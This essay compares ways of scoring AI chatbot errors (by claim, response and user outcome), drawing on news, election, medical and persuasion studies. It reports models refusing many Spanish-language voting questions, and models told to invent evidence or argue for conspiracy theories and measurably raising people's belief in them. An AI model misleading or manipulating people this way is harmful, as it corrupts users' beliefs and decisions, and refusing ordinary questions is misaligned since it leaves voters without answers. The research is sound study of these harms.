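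Publishing the number of errors at each severity level avoids having to choose weights. If one model makes fewer errors at every level, it is better whatever the weights are. If it makes fewer severe errors but more mild ones, readers can decide how to trade them off. OpenAI's reports on GPT-5 separated major errors from minor ones, but only in the response-level rate, and used a model to classify the errors.

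### Accurate news that still misleads

Journalists define seriousness differently. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC organised a test of how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answer questions about the news. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries rated more than 3,000 answers in 14 languages (EBU, 2025). They did not know which assistant had written each answer, according to the German broadcaster DW, which took part.

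The journalists judged each answer separately on accuracy, sourcing, context and whether it distinguished opinion from fact. In a toolkit based on the results, the EBU and BBC define a significant issue as one that could materially mislead the user. The main results were:

| | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Any problem | 81% |
| At least one significant issue | 45% |
| Serious sourcing problems | 31% |
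| Major accuracy problems | 20% |

According to The News International's *AI assistants distort news in nearly half their responses, EBU–BBC study finds*, 81% of answers had some problem, including 36% that had only lesser problems. Counting only serious problems therefore lowers the failure rate from 81% to 45%.

At least 25% of answers had a significant issue but no major accuracy problem. These make up more than half of the answers with a significant issue, and a fact check could have passed most of them. For example, a grader who checks only whether a minister resigned would pass an answer that credits the wrong newspaper or none. A claim-level check could catch some wrong attributions by treating "the BBC reported" as part of the claim, but it would miss absent attributions because the answer contains no such claim to check.

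However, the raters had a stake in the results. Journalists have good professional reasons to care about attribution, but they also work for organisations that lose readers when it is missing. In the report, the EBU and BBC recommend prominent links to original content and making public broadcasters' material easier to find. A reader who wants to know only whether a law has passed might not consider a missing source serious. The study does not seem to have been repeated in 2026, and Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still gave the 2025 figures in July.

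A study by Forum AI, a company that evaluates chatbots' answers about the news, found a similar gap. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36% of answers about elections contained a factual error, but 90% failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. At least 54% of the answers failed without a factual error. Experts judged more than 12,500 responses across the whole study, according to Anchor Change, a newsletter whose author was one of the experts.

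This kind of combined failure rate rises with every criterion an evaluator adds. If answers failed each of three independent criteria 36% of the time, 74% would fail at least one. The 90% therefore reflects the number of criteria as much as the chatbots' performance, and the separate rates are more useful. Jordaan (2026), in *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure*, likewise describes chatbots that got facts right but failed on context and judgement, which could lend legitimacy to conspiracy theories.

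### Mistakes that could cost a vote

The seriousness of an error is easier to define when the reader has a specific task. Before the November 2026 US midterm elections, a nonprofit commissioned a test of seven AI services, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Gemini, using questions that people commonly type into Google. Innovating for the Public Good's *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026) gives results for a sample of answers from October. On voting logistics, such as deadlines and required documents, 13.9% of answers misstated a fact or gave outdated information, and 5.9% could cause someone to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step.

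An answer can mislead by leaving out a required step without stating anything false, so the misleading and inaccurate answers may overlap only partly. If all of the misleading answers were also inaccurate, about four in ten of the inaccurate ones could have deprived someone of a vote. Measuring the error rate per claim would have made both problems look small. If every answer contained ten claims and each inaccurate answer had one false claim, only 1.4% of claims would be false.

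Across all the election questions, 5.1% of answers had a clear factual error, and 10.9% had either a clear error or a misleading claim. So more than half of the answers in that 10.9% were misleading but had no clear error. The nonprofit's announcement doesn't give the size of the October sample, who judged the answers or how well the judges agreed, so it's hard to know how reliable the distinction between "clear error" and "misleading" was.

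Claude gave wrong or outdated answers about voting in one case in three, Copilot in one in four and ChatGPT in one in ten. The announcement doesn't break down the 5.9% by service, so a ranking by serious errors could be different.

Neither error rate includes refusals, which don't misinform voters but still leave them without an answer. When the researchers asked voting questions in Spanish, 32% of the responses were refusals, error messages or blank, compared with 14% for the same questions in English. Other evaluators count incomplete answers as failures. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reported on a study in which nearly a third of voting answers were incomplete or outdated, a category too broad to compare directly with the 13.9%.

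### Potential harm and actual harm

All of these ratings concern harm that an error could cause, and none of the raters followed a patient or voter to see what happened. Wu and colleagues warn that their rates do not estimate how often patients come to harm, and when Asgari and colleagues call an error major, they assume that nobody corrects it.

That condition matters because people may notice some kinds of error more easily than others. A doctor who reads a note after a consultation may well spot a symptom that the patient never mentioned, but has to remember the conversation to spot one that was left out. Suppose doctors caught 80% of the major hallucinations in Asgari and colleagues' notes and 40% of the major omissions. About 17 of the 84 hallucinations and 172 of the 286 omissions would remain, and omissions would make up 91% of the uncorrected major errors instead of 77%. These catch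 rates are invented, but severity ratings based on the text alone don't measure how often doctors would catch each kind of error.

Engineers have long dealt with this by rating a possible failure on how bad it would be, how likely it is and how easily someone would detect it. *Evaluating Patient Safety Risks in Generative AI* (Bednarczyk, Zaghir and colleagues, 2026) adapts one such method (failure mode, effects and criticality analysis) to clinical text written by language models. Asking experts to estimate likelihood and ease of detection would make their assumptions visible, but would also give them more to disagree about.

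Experts also have to imagine a typical reader. A wrong registration deadline is serious for someone who has just moved house but harmless for someone who registered years ago. To judge how an error might affect a reader, the journalists, doctors and election researchers each had to guess what that reader already knew.

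## What happens to people who use the answers

The most direct evidence on which errors matter comes from studies that give people the answers and record what they decide, believe or do. Few studies do this, and most of those don't measure real harm, because participants only imagine an illness or state an intention.

### Medical advice from three chatbots

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and gave each one or two descriptions of a patient at home, such as a student who suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. Participants chose what to do from five options, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named every medical condition they considered relevant. Three doctors had written the ten scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each. Four other doctors, who did not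 know the intended answers, listed the plausible conditions.

The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three chatbots or to a control group, which could use any source they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went directly to a trusted website such as that of the National Health Service. Each group gave 600 responses. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models:

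| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model names one while talking to a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| User's final answer includes one | Below 34.5% | Below 34.5% | Below 34.5% |
| Model alone picks the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| User picks the right course of action | Below 44.2% | Below 44.2% | Below 44.2% |

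The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, which means that no more than about 48% of the control group named one. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing the right course of action. About 43% of all responses on this question were right, compared with 20% for random guessing, and participants in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

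### Where the information was lost

Averaged over the three models, a relevant condition appeared in 95% of cases when the models worked alone, 69% when they conversed with users, and less than 34.5% of the users' answers. The first drop came partly from users leaving out information. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read, users began with only part of the necessary information, though in seven of those they mentioned more symptoms later. One participant with the gallstones scenario never said where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

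The models also gave some bad answers. Two participants described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, all signs of bleeding around the brain, but only one said that the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o told that person to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. In another conversation, a model recommended calling both an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency number.

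The second drop happened after the models had suggested a relevant condition. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were on the doctors' lists. Participants named an average of 1.33 conditions, and 38.7% of these were on the lists, so they were only slightly better at choosing among the suggestions than someone picking at random.

The score for these conversations therefore depends on the unit. If each suggested condition counts as a claim, 34% were right. If a conversation passes when at least one suggestion is right, 69% passed. Judged by the user's final answer, fewer than 34.5% succeeded. The claim-level and task-level figures may be close because users adopt one suggestion and can't tell which ones are right. Their success rate would then be roughly the share of suggestions that are right.

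The conversation-level score did not predict which model helped users most. Command R+ named a relevant condition most often and GPT-4o least often, but Command R+ users listed the fewest relevant conditions and GPT-4o users the most. The margins of error overlap, so this reversal could be due to chance.

Part of the fall from 95% probably comes from the scoring rule, which counts an answer as right if any condition in it matches the doctors' list. A model that names five conditions has more chances to match than a participant who names one. The rule does not explain why chatbot users did worse than the control group, since it applied to both.

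### Substitutes for real users

Bean and colleagues also tested whether an evaluation without users could have predicted these results. They scored the models on 236 medical licensing questions from MedQA about the same conditions. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20% on the scenario.

The researchers then replaced the participants with GPT-4o, instructed to act as a patient without medical knowledge. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases and chose the right course of action in 57.3%, both higher than for people. Their results were also much more uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right action or none did. When simulated patients did 10 points better on one scenario than on another, people did only 2 to 3 points better at choosing an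 action and no better at naming conditions.

All three chatbots date from 2024, and newer models may ask better questions. But ChatGPT Health, a newer product, often misjudged urgency in a study by Ramaswamy and colleagues that used written cases rather than real users. According to *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of advice on how urgently to seek care, the product recommended care that was not urgent enough in 51.6% of clear emergencies and overly urgent care in 64.8% of cases that people could have managed at home. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) reports that, in the same study, when the patient's family or friends played down the symptoms, the advice in borderline cases shifted significantly, mostly towards less urgent care.

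People keep more of a model's accuracy when they don't have to describe the problem themselves. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), participants answered questions on which guessing would be right half the time. They scored 55% alone and 71% after interacting with a model that scored 75%, gaining 16 of the 20 points that separated them from it.

### Claim accuracy and political persuasion

Unlike medical scenarios, which have a right answer, persuasion studies measure how much people's views change. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 UK adults and 19 language models. The models tried to persuade participants of a position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared them with a control group.

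GPT-4o extracted 466,769 checkable claims from the conversations, and a version with web search rated the accuracy of each from 0 to 100. On a sample of messages, its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of the claims above 50, which counted as accurate.

The number of claims strongly predicted persuasion. Across prompts, each additional claim was associated with a further shift of 0.3 points. A prompt to provide facts and evidence moved participants by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a prompt that only told the model to be persuasive. But the facts-and-evidence prompt also made the claims of the most persuasive models less accurate. Under that prompt, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, and 62% were accurate. With other prompts, it made fewer than 10, and 78% were accurate.

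Several changes to the models affected persuasion and accuracy in different ways:

| Change | Persuasion, in points | Accurate claims, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Open models, with a second model choosing the most persuasive reply | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Open models, trained on successful conversations | +0.3 (not significant) | +4.9 |
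| Llama 3.1 405B, told to fabricate information | −0.7 (not significant) | −2.5 |

The last two rows don't support the idea that falsehoods persuade, though the first two could suggest it. Hackenburg and colleagues also compared all their experimental conditions and found that, for a given total number of claims, conversations with more false claims were not significantly more persuasive. The models probably became less accurate as a side effect of making more claims. The direct test of fabrication was weak, though, because the instruction raised the share of false claims by only 2.5 points.

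A claim error rate would also understate how much false information the most persuasive conversations contained. In the 500 conversations that the researchers expected to be most persuasive, models made 22.1 claims on average and 29.7% were inaccurate, or about 6.6 false claims per conversation. The overall averages were 5.6 claims and 16%, or about 0.9 false claims. The error rate in those 500 was less than twice the overall rate, but participants read about seven times as many false claims per conversation.

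These shifts don't measure harm, because most political positions are neither true nor false, and someone who changes their mind after reading accurate evidence has not been harmed. The study does show that the accuracy of a text's claims is a poor guide to how much the text influences readers. A month later, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

### Conspiracy theories and mostly accurate claims

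Changes in belief are easier to judge when the belief is false. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 3,996 Americans in four experiments to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A model then argued for or against it. In the first three experiments, a separate fact-check rated 91% of the theories as false. In the second experiment, GPT-4o had permission to invent evidence. In the third, it had to use only accurate arguments:

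| GPT-4o's task | Arguments allowed | False claims | Change in belief, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argue for the theory | Invented evidence | 22.8% | +11.9 |
| Argue for the theory | Accurate only | 5.9% | +4.6 |
| Argue against the theory | Invented evidence | 4.5% | −12.9 |
| Argue against the theory | Accurate only | 4.0% | −11.0 |

The second and third rows have similar claim error rates, but participants' beliefs moved in opposite directions. An evaluator who looked only at the share of false claims would see little difference between a conversation that promoted a conspiracy theory and one that argued against it.

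The instruction to be accurate reduced the effect of arguing for a conspiracy theory in two ways. In 15% of those conversations, GPT-4o did not make the case for the theory, often because it began presenting accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief fell by 14.4 points. In the rest, it argued for the theory and kept 64% of its earlier effect, even though the share of false claims was about three quarters lower. Costello and colleagues suggest that it misled people by emphasising suggestive facts and leaving out context. In the second experiment, even the quarter of pro-conspiracy conversations with the most accurate claims raised belief by 11.5 points, almost as much as the average.

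Newer models gave a similar result in the fourth experiment, which randomly assigned participants to one of four models. When the models had to argue for the theories, the results were:

| | False claims | Change in belief, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40.7% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 82.1% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.6% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6% | −14.0 |

Among the three models that mostly followed the instruction, the one with the fewest false claims increased belief the most. GPT-5.2 made few false claims because it usually refused or argued against the theory. A very low claim error rate coincided with a good outcome here, but among the models with higher rates, the rate did not predict which one misled people most.

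The result also depends on which outcome researchers measure. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a social media post before and after the conversation and rated how likely they would be to share it. Arguing against a theory cut the proportion who would post in support of it by 24 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.6 changed private beliefs most when arguing for a theory, but it raised that proportion by only 9 points, which was not quite significant. The misleading conversations did much less damage when measured by what people would post than when measured by what they believed.

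Users' impressions would have been a poor warning. In the first two experiments, participants rated the arguments for the theories as stronger than those against them. Ratings favoured the debunking conversations when the researchers pooled all four experiments and excluded models that had ignored their instructions. Many cases of this kind would be missing from user-flagged errors, which OpenAI uses in its recent tests.

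These experiments measure what models can do when told to mislead people who are already unsure, not how often ordinary answers have this effect. They also give a reason to check individual claims. After the conversations in the second experiment, another copy of GPT-4o rebutted the specific false claims, and belief fell to 3.2 points below where it had started. By then, participants had also learned that the chatbot had probably misled them, which may explain part of the drop.

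### How many people see an error

An error's total effect depends on how many people see it and how strongly it affects each of them. Allen, Watts and Rand measured both in a 2024 paper in *Science* about COVID-19 vaccine content on Facebook. They studied links to news stories and other pages, not AI answers, but they directly compared false content with misleading content that is often accurate.

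Researchers showed thousands of people headlines from 130 vaccine stories and measured the effect on their intention to get vaccinated, according to MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024). They used the results to predict the effect of 13,206 links widely viewed on Facebook in the first three months of 2021. The best predictor was how strongly a headline suggested that the vaccine was bad for people's health. This held whether or not the headline was true, according to *Study: Truthful yet misleading Facebook posts drove COVID vaccine reluctance*, from CIDRAP, a University of Minnesota news service.

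| | Flagged as false by fact-checkers | Unflagged but sceptical of vaccines |
|---|---|---|
| Effect per view | Larger | Smaller |
| Views | 8.7 million | Hundreds of millions |
| Estimated effect on vaccination intentions, per Facebook user | −0.05 points | −2.28 points |

In the experiments, posts with false claims lowered intentions by 1.5 points. Flagged posts had 8.7 million views, which is 0.037 views per user for about 233 million American users. Multiplying this by 1.5 gives 0.056 points, close to the published estimate of 0.05. The unflagged content had 46 times the total effect, although each view had a smaller effect, so it must have had more than 46 times as many views, or over 400 million.

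One *Chicago Tribune* story had 54.9 million views, more than six times as many as all the flagged content combined. Its headline said that a healthy doctor had died two weeks after a COVID vaccine and that officials were investigating why. The article acknowledged that the cause of death was uncertain, but MIT Sloan points out that most people who see a headline on social media probably never open the story.

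The 46-fold difference is an estimate from a model. The experiments measured intentions after people read a headline in a survey, whereas some people who saw a link on Facebook must have scrolled past it. Unflagged content can also include false claims that fact-checkers missed, so the comparison isn't purely between false and true statements. But the gap is large enough that moderate errors in the estimated effects would not reverse the ranking.

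The equivalent of views for AI answers is how often people ask a question. A test set that weights every question equally can't show whether an error reaches ten people or ten million. Tests on prompts representative of real use, such as those in OpenAI's GPT-5 report, come closer to showing this.

### Which score best predicts harm

No published study seems to have scored the same answers by claim and by response and then tested which score better predicted what users did. Hackenburg and colleagues came close by relating the number of false claims to attitude change, but they did not score whole answers. Bean and colleagues scored conversations in several ways, but did not set out to compare the scores as predictors. So the case for each unit rests partly on reasoning.

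A simple model of harm helps to separate what the scores measure. For each kind of question *i*, let *n* be the number of people who ask it, *f* the chance that the answer is flawed, *u* the chance that a user acts on the flaw, and *c* the cost if they do. The expected harm is

$$H = \sum_i n_i f_i u_i c_i$$

Claim-level and response-level scores estimate *f*, using different definitions of a flaw. Expert severity ratings estimate *c*. Allen, Watts and Rand add *n*. Only studies of users can measure *u*.

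Claim-level scores are most informative about harm when a decision depends on a single fact, such as a dose or a deadline, because the false claim then causes the wrong decision. They are also useful when users choose among several suggestions without being able to tell which are right, as many of Bean and colleagues' participants seem to have done. Costello and colleagues provide some experimental support, since an instruction to make only accurate claims cut the harmful effect by almost two thirds. But the truthful arguments for conspiracy theories in their study also show how misleading a low claim error rate can be.

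The best reason to score whole responses is that people act on what an answer tells them overall. GPT-4o's advice to lie down in a dark room might contain no false claim, but a doctor who knew the whole scenario would fail it. A response-level score catches this kind of failure only if the grader considers the advice, the omissions and the overall impression. If the grader simply fails every response that contains a false claim, the score will miss the same problems that the claim checks miss.

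A task-level score is the only one that includes what users do with an answer, but it mixes the model's errors with theirs. If a third of users reach the right conclusion, a developer can't tell from that figure whether the model needs better medical knowledge or clearer explanations, or whether users ignored it. Recording what users said and what the model suggested, as Bean and colleagues did, helps to separate these causes. Users' mistakes are still partly the developer's concern, because a chatbot that asks good questions could prevent some of them. Doctors ask questions because they don't expect patients to know which symptoms matter. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* cites a classic study in which doctors' diagnoses from the referral letter and the patient's history matched the final diagnosis for 66 of 80 new patients.

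Task-level studies are slow. Bean and colleagues finished collecting data in October 2024 and published in February 2026, after OpenAI had released GPT-5 and GPT-5.2. They paid participants £2.25 each, only about £2,900 in total, but also needed seven doctors to prepare the scenarios and answers.

Detecting small improvements takes many responses because each response yields only one right or wrong decision. With 600 responses per group and a success rate of about 43%, the margin of error on the difference between two groups is 5.6 points. Reliably detecting a 3-point improvement would take about 4,300 responses per group. A claim-level evaluation, by contrast, doesn't require recruiting users.

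Bean and colleagues have published their scenarios and code, so other researchers could repeat the study with much less preparation. Repeating it with current chatbots would show whether people now benefit more from them, although newer models may have been trained on the scenarios.
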